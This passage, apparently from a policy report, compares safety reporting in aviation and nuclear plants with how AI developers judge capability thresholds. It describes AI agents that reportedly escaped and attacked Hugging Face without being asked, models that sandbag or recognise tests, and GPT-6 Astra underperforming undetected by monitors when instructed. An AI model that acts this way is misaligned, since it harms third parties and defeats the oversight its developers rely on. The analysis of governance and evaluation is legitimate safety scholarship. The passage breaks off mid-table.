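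Most reports therefore lead to no action individually and matter mainly as part of a pattern. That pattern can also mislead, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to write them. Reports from charter operators in one programme fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that flying may have become safer, but also that fewer people may have been reporting.

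### When airline, union and regulator review a report together

Many airlines also run their own programmes, which, unlike NASA, can question the reporter and arrange a remedy. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), a committee reviews each report, with one member each from the company's management, the employees' union and the FAA.

Suppose a first officer reports setting the wrong altitude and noticing it only when a controller called. The committee first decides whether to accept the report. If it does, neither the FAA nor the company may use the report to punish the first officer. The committee may then interview the crew and recommend a remedy, such as an hour in a simulator. The first officer must complete any required training to keep the protection, but the training does not go into the officer's personnel file.

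The members have to reach consensus, meaning that each can live with the decision even if they don't think it is the best one. The FAA tells the three parties to let their representatives decide without interference from their bosses. If the committee cannot agree about an apparent violation, the FAA's member decides whether to accept the report, so the union can argue for the employee who filed it but cannot veto enforcement.

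If the cause lies with the company, such as a confusing checklist, the committee sends a recommendation to the head of the relevant department. The company may decline it, but the programme's manager must then record the refusal in a database "along with the reason why it was not implemented." The union and the FAA can see this record, which is much like the written reasons for not acting that device makers keep. Once a year the committee also checks whether earlier remedies worked and whether later changes at the company have undone them.

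The FAA's provision for reopening a closed report is narrower. The committee may reopen a report if new evidence shows that the reporter should not have received protection, and it can then make further safety recommendations. If a second crew repeats an error, such as setting the wrong altitude, the first crew's report is not automatically reopened.

### Where just culture draws the line

The FAA's company programmes base their rules for excluding reports on the just-culture distinction between honest error and recklessness or concealment. Conduct is reckless if it shows "gross disregard for, or deliberate indifference to, safety", and intentional if the person knew it broke a rule. The committee excludes reports of either, as well as reports that involve crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsification. It can make an exception for a pilot who broke a rule to deal with an emergency. It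 may also exclude someone who repeats an error the programme has already addressed.

These definitions settle some cases easily when applied to AI developers' alert queues. An engineer who reads an alert carefully but misjudges it has made an honest error, while one who closes 200 alerts unread and marks them "reviewed" has falsified a record. Neither judgment depends on how badly things turned out, which gives some protection against outcome bias.

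Shortcuts that everybody takes are harder to handle. Suppose reviewers must check a second log before closing an alert, but the whole team skips this when the queue is long, and the managers know. Each reviewer knowingly breaks the rule, so a strict reading of the FAA's definition would exclude their reports. Yet the company badly needs to hear about this habit. Such cases are commonly judged by the substitution test, which is whether a colleague with the same training would have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual will not fix much, and the managers who tolerated the shortcut bear more of the responsibility.

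### Corrective action at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants rely less on people reporting their own mistakes. Federal rules require plants to find and correct problems promptly, and to establish the cause of significant ones so that they do not recur. Each plant does this through a corrective-action programme. An employee who notices something wrong, whether a dead indicator light or a failed pump, writes a condition report. The threshold for reporting is deliberately low, and a plant may collect thousands of reports a year.

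Managers then grade each report by significance. Minor problems are repaired and recorded in the trend data, while serious ones get a full root-cause investigation. The programme assigns each remedy to someone with a due date and tracks it to completion.

When the threshold for reporting is low, staff don't have to decide whether something is important before they report it. Whoever grades the report decides instead, and if they grade it wrongly, a serious problem can go unnoticed among thousands of trivial ones. This happened at General Motors when engineers classified the faulty ignition switch as a matter of convenience.

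The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also has a procedure for disagreements among its own staff. An employee who thinks the agency has made a wrong decision can file a differing professional opinion. A panel that was not involved in the decision studies the objection and reports in writing. One of its members is chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior official then decides, and the employee can appeal. Like NASA's dissent process, this gives the employee a written answer from someone other than the manager who made the decision.

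### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio came close to a serious accident despite having a corrective-action programme. Cooling water containing boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction, leaked through a cracked nozzle in the lid of the reactor vessel, and the acid ate a hole through 6.63 inches (17 cm) of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about 3/8 inch (1 cm) thick, which was not meant to bear the pressure, still held in the coolant. Workers discovered the hole in March 2002, after a nozzle they were repairing tipped to one side. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* says they found it by chance.

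Signs of a leak had appeared at Davis-Besse for years. Boric acid had clogged filters, collected on the fins of air coolers and piled up on the reactor vessel's lid, according to NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* (2014). The NRC writes that the plant "missed" these signs, but staff had seen some of them. In April 2000 they found acid on the lid, removed build-up and made repairs, but did not discover that a nozzle was leaking.

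The deposits seemed harmless because the industry and the NRC both expected leaking water to flash into steam and leave dry crystals, which hardly corrode steel. But NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* cites tests of leaking nozzles in which acid solutions corroded steel at up to about 4 inches a year. At that rate, acid would get through the lid in about 20 months, less than the time between the April 2000 inspection and the next refuelling shutdown. Some NRC staff knew about these tests, but most did not. At least twice before, Davis-Besse had put off dealing with a known leak because it wrongly assumed that corrosion would be slow.

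In 2001, inspectors found a dangerous type of crack in nozzles at another plant, Oconee. The NRC asked operators of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. By the end of November, cracked nozzles had been found at every other American reactor from Davis-Besse's manufacturer. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy, wanted to delay its inspection until the plant's refuelling shutdown in the spring. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, but accepted FirstEnergy's case for running it until 16 February 2002, with some extra precautions.

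The NRC's task force concluded that the damage at Davis-Besse was preventable, and blamed both the agency and the plant for failing to follow up what they knew from other reactors. The agency's senior managers endorsed 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations. The NRC also found that a weak safety culture had led the plant to often postpone inspections and maintenance that could have revealed the problem. A programme that tracks tasks to completion can do little when a plant keeps postponing them.

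FirstEnergy agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to defer prosecution. It accepted that the government could prove employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past the end of 2001. A jury convicted two of the three people charged, and both received probation and small fines. As at General Motors, the criminal cases concerned what people told the regulator rather than the earlier judgment that the deposits could wait.

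In 2010, staff at Davis-Besse again found cracks in the nozzles, this time during an inspection that the NRC required. The NRC believes that without this inspection the damage could have progressed as it had before 2002. The inspection was already due, so nobody had to interpret a clogged filter or argue for a shutdown.

### Why a near miss can reassure people

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University studied how people interpret near misses. In one experiment, students and NASA staff judged a manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the outcome varied. In one, the mission went well. In another, a flaw the manager had not investigated caused a problem, and only a lucky alignment with the sun saved the mission. In the third,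 the same flaw destroyed it. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the success, and much lower after the failure.

In another experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive on through bad weather or stop. Those who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive, even though everyone was given the same probability of damage. They seem to have understood the odds but still felt safer.

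Later work by the two researchers with Matthew Cronin suggests that the way a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. People who heard that a storm had done no harm tended to relax, but a detail showing how close the harm had come, such as a tree landing on a neighbour's car, made them more cautious. The choices were mostly hypothetical, with little at stake, so the results are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a control room.

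A near miss can reasonably provide some reassurance. Suppose engineers think a fault destroys an aircraft either 1% or 20% of the times it occurs, and consider the two rates equally likely. Their average estimate is 10.5%. If the fault then occurs once and the aircraft lands safely, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5%.

The same event also shows that the fault happens. If the engineers had expected it on one flight in 1,000 and now expect it on one in 50, their estimate of the danger per flight rises about 18-fold, from about one in 9,500 to one in 530. People who find the near miss comforting are responding to the safe landing and overlooking the much stronger evidence that the fault is more common than expected. NASA's managers did something similar when they counted each safe shuttle flight as evidence that the next would be safe, which was part of the normalisation of deviance.

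### Close calls before the 2025 Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a charted route that passed under the approach to one of the runways. Even a helicopter flying exactly as the chart recommended would have passed only about 75 feet (23 m) below a landing aircraft.

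The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate airlines, found that years of warnings preceded the DCA midair collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the NTSB chairwoman's testimony to Congress, sets out the evidence.

| Source | What it showed near the airport | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to company programmes | 85 reports of close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Did not lead the airline or the FAA to identify the collision risk |
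| FAA software that flags risky events | 874 flagged events, June 2022 to May 2025 | Reviewers classified none as a near midair collision |
| Radar records | 348 passes within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA had not used them to track close encounters before the accident |
| Cockpit collision alarms | About 15 a month, April 2023 to March 2025 | Helicopter operators were largely unaware that they had set them off |
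| Tower controllers' working group | The route ran too close to landing aircraft | The FAA did not adopt proposals to move or remove it |

The 874 flagged events most resemble an AI developer's closed alerts. The reviewers mainly asked whether anyone had broken a rule. At this airport, controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of other traffic by sight, so two aircraft could pass alarmingly close without anyone breaking a rule. The reviewers also did not normally check pilots' reports. They could therefore judge rule compliance correctly in every case and still miss the danger.

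The FAA has a partial excuse, because the pilots' reports came to only about 18 a year, while NASA alone receives about 100,000. But the tower's controllers had already noticed the pattern. They first proposed moving or removing the route after a near miss in 2013, in the same area as the later collision, and members of the group recalled that their superiors never explained why they did not act. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart. It refused because the term applied to movements on the ground and did not fit the chart's specifications. That reason would satisfy a rule that only required the FAA to give one, but it has nothing to do with whether aircraft might collide.

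Flying's *NTSB Issues Recommendations After Fatal D.C. Collision* reports that the NTSB included the FAA's "failure to act on recommendations to mitigate the risk of a midair collision" in the probable cause. The FAA removed the dangerous section of the route from its charts on 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the accident.

One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been triggering alarms in airliners, which suggests that earlier notification could have helped. The NTSB wants the FAA to promptly notify everyone involved in such events. It has also asked for an objective definition of a close encounter, so that the count no longer depends on each reviewer's judgment of what is dangerous.

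On the night of the collision, a single controller was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes, although enough staff were present to split the work. Until 2023, the tower's supervisor had to log the time and reason for combining the two positions. The tower then dropped this requirement, and Homendy writes that this made supervisors less likely to consider the risk. This finding is the NTSB investigators' judgment rather than a measurement, but it led them to recommend that every tower record its reasons for combining positions.

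### What protection gains and what it costs

The case for protected reporting is that it produces information nobody could get otherwise. NASA says its system contributed to the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments, and to the training that teaches crews to challenge a captain. NASA also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

Promising not to punish people who report their mistakes reduces accountability more if someone else already knew about the event. If a pilot's report is the only evidence of a mistake, the regulator gives up very little, because without the promise there would probably have been no report and no case. The FAA's company programmes therefore relax the deadline for such reports. The FAA gives up more when it already has radar evidence and waives a penalty it could have imposed. A pilot may then file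 a report mainly to avoid the penalty.

Critics also worry that cooperation makes regulators too lenient. In 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on dozens of jets, and an FAA supervisor let it keep flying them. After two FAA inspectors brought the case to Congress in 2008, the agency enforced its rules more strictly, and airlines abruptly grounded aircraft. Within days, people were accusing the FAA of acting "harshly and legalistically", according to Flight Safety Foundation (2008), and the transportation secretary appointed a team to review the agency's safety culture. Southwest's disclosure had helped the FAA learn about the missed inspections, but it did not excuse letting the jets fly before the airline had inspected them.

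Secrecy also limits public scrutiny. Federal law can shield these reports from disclosure, so passengers cannot see which remedies an airline has declined or why. In Bovens's terms, the company answers to a forum made up of its own managers, its union and its regulator. Its members can ask good questions, but outsiders have to trust them to do so.

Formal protection also does not guarantee that staff feel safe reporting. Controllers at the Washington tower filed about 40 confidential reports a year and told investigators they were comfortable doing so. Yet some other FAA employees feared retaliation, and one safety specialist would speak to the NTSB only after retiring. The FAA reassigned the tower's managers after the collision, which the NTSB thought inconsistent with a positive safety culture. Managers should have to answer for their decisions, but the officials who had failed to act on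 the tower's proposals ranked above its managers.

A reporting system can protect people who report problems without also protecting those who decide to ignore the reports. For example, the FAA could promise never to punish a controller for describing a close call and still require a named official to explain why the agency did not change the route.

Protecting people who report near misses would be most useful to an AI developer for learning what its logs don't record, such as what an engineer thought when closing an alert or whether a manager had told the team to hurry. Only the people involved can supply this information, and they have the most reason to keep quiet if the alert turns out to have been real.

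## How AI developers decide that a result is below the danger line

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to get a warning before a model has harmed anyone. If a result falls below the capability threshold, the developer can usually continue without stronger safeguards. The finding then has the same effect as dismissing a warning, but nobody has much reason to look at the result again.

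### Who tests, who interprets and who decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in use in September 2026, covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at "Critical" could open an unprecedented route to severe harm, so it needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

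OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests for dangerous abilities. For each test, they set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have the ability. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores are below the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a study by an outside laboratory.

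OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, appoints the group's members and can act without consulting them. The board can reverse the decision. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) adds that the board and its safety committee can delay a release until their concerns are addressed.

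Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies less on test scores. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Its staff instead assess the models' abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards together in periodic Risk Reports, and rate the overall risk. Some thresholds still contain numbers. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause.

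Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy gave the final decision to its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic says its current governance commitments are similar.

Google DeepMind tests its models against its Critical Capability Levels, and has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. But Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives. An outsider who doubted one of the company's findings would not know whom to ask.

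| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests? | Its own staff, plus outside testers if OpenAI thinks a release warrants them | Mainly its own staff |
| Who interprets them? | The Safety Advisory Group | The authors of the Risk Report, sometimes checked by outside reviewers |
| Is there a written reason for "not crossed"? | Yes, OpenAI documents the group's decision and reasoning | Yes, in the Risk Report |
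| How can staff object? | Through a policy for raising concerns | Earlier versions let staff report suspected breaches anonymously |
| When does it test again? | Before each major release or after a significant change in how people can use a model | As it prepares further Risk Reports |
| What does it publish? | Results and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions | The Risk Report, with redactions |

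OpenAI's staff can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which gives them a basis for disagreeing. However, the framework describes no way for an outvoted member of the group to record an objection or take it to the board. NASA's dissent process allows both. OpenAI promises to investigate reports that someone broke the policy, but the group can follow every step and still reach the wrong conclusion. An employee could raise a wrong conclusion as a concern about how OpenAI applies the policy, but it is unclear whether anyone would have to respond.

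In its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. A finding that a model has not crossed the danger line therefore becomes less reliable over time. OpenAI says it will reassess its evaluations "as needed" but sets no date for retesting existing models.

### Why "below the threshold" is a judgment

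Suppose a model solves 37 of 50 hacking tasks, or 74%, and the developer's danger line is 80%. The model is below the line, but another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of underlying success rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 60% to 84%. A model that could solve 80% of all such tasks would solve 37 or fewer out of 50 about 19% of the time.

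If every success rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is now about a 13% chance that the model's true rate is above 80%. As with alerts on a monitor, the right response depends on the stakes. If the extra safeguards would prevent the harm, it makes sense to treat the model as over the danger line whenever the harm would be more than about eight times as bad as the burden of the safeguards.

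The developer could reduce the uncertainty by using more tasks. If the model solved 148 of 200, also 74%, the interval would run from about 68% to just under 80%. But realistic tasks are expensive to build, and although a larger test reduces the role of luck in which tasks the model faces, it doesn't correct a mistake that affects every task.

Weak elicitation is one such mistake. Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, for example by giving it good tools, enough time and several attempts. If three of the 13 failures happened because a tool crashed or the time limit was too short, the model would have scored 40 out of 50, or exactly 80%, on a fair test. OpenAI tries to avoid this by testing at the highest settings, with the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses, but an attacker with months to spare may still get more out of the model.

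A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model could also deliberately fail some tasks to appear less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing.

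OpenAI had instructed Astra to evade the monitors, so this is not evidence that the model underperforms without being told to. But it makes a low score weaker evidence of inability than it used to be, even when the model's written reasoning contains nothing suspicious. OpenAI's framework recommends finding a way to overcome sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. In the example, a developer that allowed for five deliberate failures would treat the score as 42 out of 50, or 84%, which would put the model over the line.

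High scores can also mislead, if a model saw the answers during training. Developers can check for this by writing new tasks, since solving a new, difficult task shows that the model has the ability. It is harder to rule out that a model failed only because the testers didn't find the right approach. Errors in these tests are therefore more likely to make a model look safe than dangerous.

Developers also choose where to draw the line. They want to know whether a model could help someone attack a power company, but they test this indirectly, for example by checking whether it can solve 80% of a set of exercises. OpenAI's framework therefore lets the advisory group weigh all the evidence, including how well designed the tests were. This is sensible, but it means two careful people can look at the same results and disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

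### Whether OpenAI's models had reached "Critical" in July 2026

Such a disagreement became public after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was treating as High for cybersecurity, and a more capable model that it had not released. Critics thought the break-in showed that OpenAI's models were already Critical.

Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out novel attacks from start to finish against well-defended targets when given only a general goal. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

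Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, collected the critics' arguments. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading supported this. But he also saw room for dispute, because the flaws the agents exploited may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

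The first description probably does not fit what happened in July, because one campaign against a few systems cannot show that a model could do the same to "many" critical systems. The second description fits much better. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, chose Hugging Face as a target themselves and worked for days without direction. They had less guidance than the definition allows, since nobody had asked them to attack a company.

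Two objections are still reasonable. Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, and the definition refers to what "a model" can do, whereas about 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI could have made either argument, but it did not answer Nolan's questions about the classification. It said it would publish a technical report after its review.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical. It gave no reason and did not separately mention the unreleased model from the July incident. Representative Casar still listed the question as unresolved in a letter of 2 September.

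The public evidence does not prove that either model was Critical, but it is strong enough that OpenAI should explain why it thinks neither was. An explanation for Sol should already exist, because the framework applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and the company has promised to document the advisory group's reasoning. If the group assessed Sol before July, someone should have reopened that assessment afterwards, because a real attack is better evidence of what a model can do than an exercise.

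This was the second such dispute in six months. Nolan reports that in February, safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model at the High level for cybersecurity, without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown that ability.

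The framework supports both readings. Its safeguards for High cyber capability include protection against misalignment during large-scale internal use, with no exception. But the nearby description of the risk refers to models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had settled the meaning before testing a model that might trigger the rule, it would not have been interpreting an ambiguous rule when one reading was much less demanding.

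### What OpenAI decided about Astra

The 7 August post was mainly about Astra, a newer model that had not taken part in the July attack. OpenAI had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. Without waiting for proof, it immediately began pausing internal activity involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended its monitoring to all the model's work with tools.

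OpenAI was right to treat its inability to show that Astra was below the threshold as a reason for caution. NASA's managers had reversed this burden of proof when they asked engineers to show that Challenger was unsafe to launch.

On 1 September, 25 days later, the company announced in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the Critical threshold. It described several kinds of evidence:

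- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.
- Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had previously known about.
- Working with experts, Astra attacked a well-defended browser and took control of the computer running it when the browser opened a web page.
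- It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

This evidence is impressive, but it covers only a few systems, and the first part of the definition requires "many". OpenAI evidently accepted strong results on a few difficult targets as a sign of what Astra could do elsewhere. That reading of the definition is sensible, but it is less strict than one that would rule out the July attack for involving too few systems or the wrong kind of flaw. OpenAI may have had good reason to classify Sol and Astra differently, since Astra performed so much better, but it has not shown where the danger line falls between them.

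OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after calling it Critical. Its Preparedness Framework allows this if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but does not define how much is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already criticised how little it said about the level of assurance OpenAI would require. OpenAI had written only "High" standards for safeguards and expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it would revise the framework, but two weeks later it still judged Astra by the 2025 definition.

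OpenAI described the safeguards a Critical model needs in the same post in which it concluded that Astra's were good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. In a simulation based on the July incident, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Other safeguards are supposed to stop harmful requests that the model does not refuse. But without a standard written beforehand, nobody outside the company can tell whether a 91.5% refusal rate was high enough.

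OpenAI deserves credit for reaching an inconvenient finding. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused some training for two weeks after the July incident, and held back its largest training run until 28 August. Its procedure can therefore produce an unwelcome answer, at least when the test results are overwhelming and the company has just had a very public accident. It is harder to know how the procedure works when a model is closer to the danger line and there has been no recent public accident.

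### Anthropic's finding of low risk and METR's objections

The first threat in Anthropic's August Risk Report is that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could sabotage the company's research or safety tests in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic rated this risk "low". That was up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

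No single test can support such a rating, so Anthropic made an argument with eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third is that its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model behaved badly only in certain situations. The argument covers models that existed on 15 July, including one Anthropic does not plan to release.

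METR, the research organisation that had studied the July intrusion, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would show if the risk were higher.

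The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Public readers saw the favourable rating without some of the evidence against it. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since details of what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But it could still have said in the public version that the missing examples made its monitoring look worse.

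METR's explanation for the low risk matters more than its agreement with the rating. Risk that is low because of good safeguards may stay low when a stronger model arrives, but if it is low because the models are not capable enough, every significant improvement is a reason to reassess it. The review appeared on 20 October, more than three months after the date the assessment covered, so even a sound conclusion about those models was becoming less useful.

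Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal report, so they could find weaknesses in the argument but could not check the underlying data for signs of trouble. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say none of their conclusions changed. That is reassuring about this review, but readers would not have seen a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

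A second dispute was more directly about a capability threshold. According to a news report republished by Webull, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold for automated AI research, because its work was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate". Models have nearly mastered a saturated test, so further improvement no longer shows up in the score. Even if such a test once showed that a model was below the threshold, it is of little use for showing the same about a stronger model.

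METR's November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In its earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the February report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". METR (2026) then published an updated review alongside the original and expected Anthropic to change its public report.

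The methods used to assess the July models will also have to work for later models, where a wrong answer may matter more. If the July models cause no disaster, outcome bias will make METR's criticisms of those methods seem fussy.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since offered outside evaluators better access. METR expects different terms for future reviews at Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. The arrangements include rules for resolving disputes, talking to employees, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. Access to employees could be especially useful, because a company's own report may not mention that some staff disagreed with the rating.

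### How outsiders score the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 criteria to compare the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have improved a great deal by adopting existing practices.

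The 12 companies' median score was 20% on governance, which includes whether anyone has the job of challenging a decision. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to a chief risk officer. The median was 17% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes setting measurable warning levels in advance. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

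The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, asked seven experts to grade companies in the summer of 2026:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | B− | C+ | C |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Overall | C+ | C | C |

It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google DeepMind appoint an executive responsible for risk. An advisory group with a veto would make it harder for a chief executive to dismiss a warning for commercial reasons. But the chief executive would still appoint its members, so OpenAI would probably have to change that too, perhaps by having the board appoint them.

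These scores are more useful for finding gaps than for deciding which company is safest. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had promised in writing, which may differ from what they do, and some of the frameworks have changed since. The institute's experts relied partly on companies' survey answers, and their evidence ended on 3 June, before the July incident. One of the seven experts also leads Encode, whose general counsel was among OpenAI's critics in the dispute over "Critical". Even a high score would not guarantee good decisions, since the Davis-Besse reactor came close to disaster under a much more developed system than any AI company has.

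Some of the gaps exist because the field is new. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that AI changes so quickly that standards have little stable scientific agreement to build on. This reasonably excuses an imprecise threshold, but it does little to excuse leaving unclear who can stop a release, since companies in other industries settled that question long ago.

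### Weaker promises to pause

A finding that a model is over the danger line matters only if the developer acts on it. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if they approached their own limits.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other companies did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz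 objects that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

Anthropic's argument has some force, because a pause by one company would not stop a dangerous model from appearing elsewhere. But it depends on a prediction, and Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen. Every company can make the same argument about its competitors. If they all do, none will pause, even if each would prefer that they all paused.

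OpenAI adopted an equivalent provision in 2025. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, on the grounds that its safeguards then do less to reduce the overall risk. It must first confirm what the competitor has done, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are better than a general exception for competition, since outsiders could at least check whether OpenAI announced the change.

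Google DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic and OpenAI, has said he would support a pause in developing the most advanced AI. The institute points out that all three would want companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None has offered to stop first. But OpenAI's two-week training pause in the summer shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work alone, at least briefly and after a serious incident.

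Milder consequences could also make honest findings easier. If calling a model Critical meant stopping indefinitely, the executives who make the final decision would have a strong reason to conclude that it fell just short. OpenAI may have found it easier to classify Astra as Critical because doing so did not prevent the release. But crossing a threshold might then change very little. Developers could avoid this by requiring some steps regardless of what competitors do, such as an outside review and a published explanation within 30 days. Neither would require a company to give up its lead, so the argument against pausing unilaterally does not apply to them.

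## What laws and proposals would have AI developers record

AI developers can rewrite their own safety policies, so some governments have turned parts of those policies into law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Union has its own rules, and six American companies made voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026.

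OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026 is a useful test of these rules. On-call staff reviewed a port sweep by AI agents and let the run continue. A break-in followed, and OpenAI had not released the main model behind it. A rule that covered this dismissal would have required OpenAI to keep a record of the decision that an outsider could later examine.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice | White House accord |
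|---|---|---|---|---|
| When must a developer report an incident? | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay | News accounts mention no deadline |
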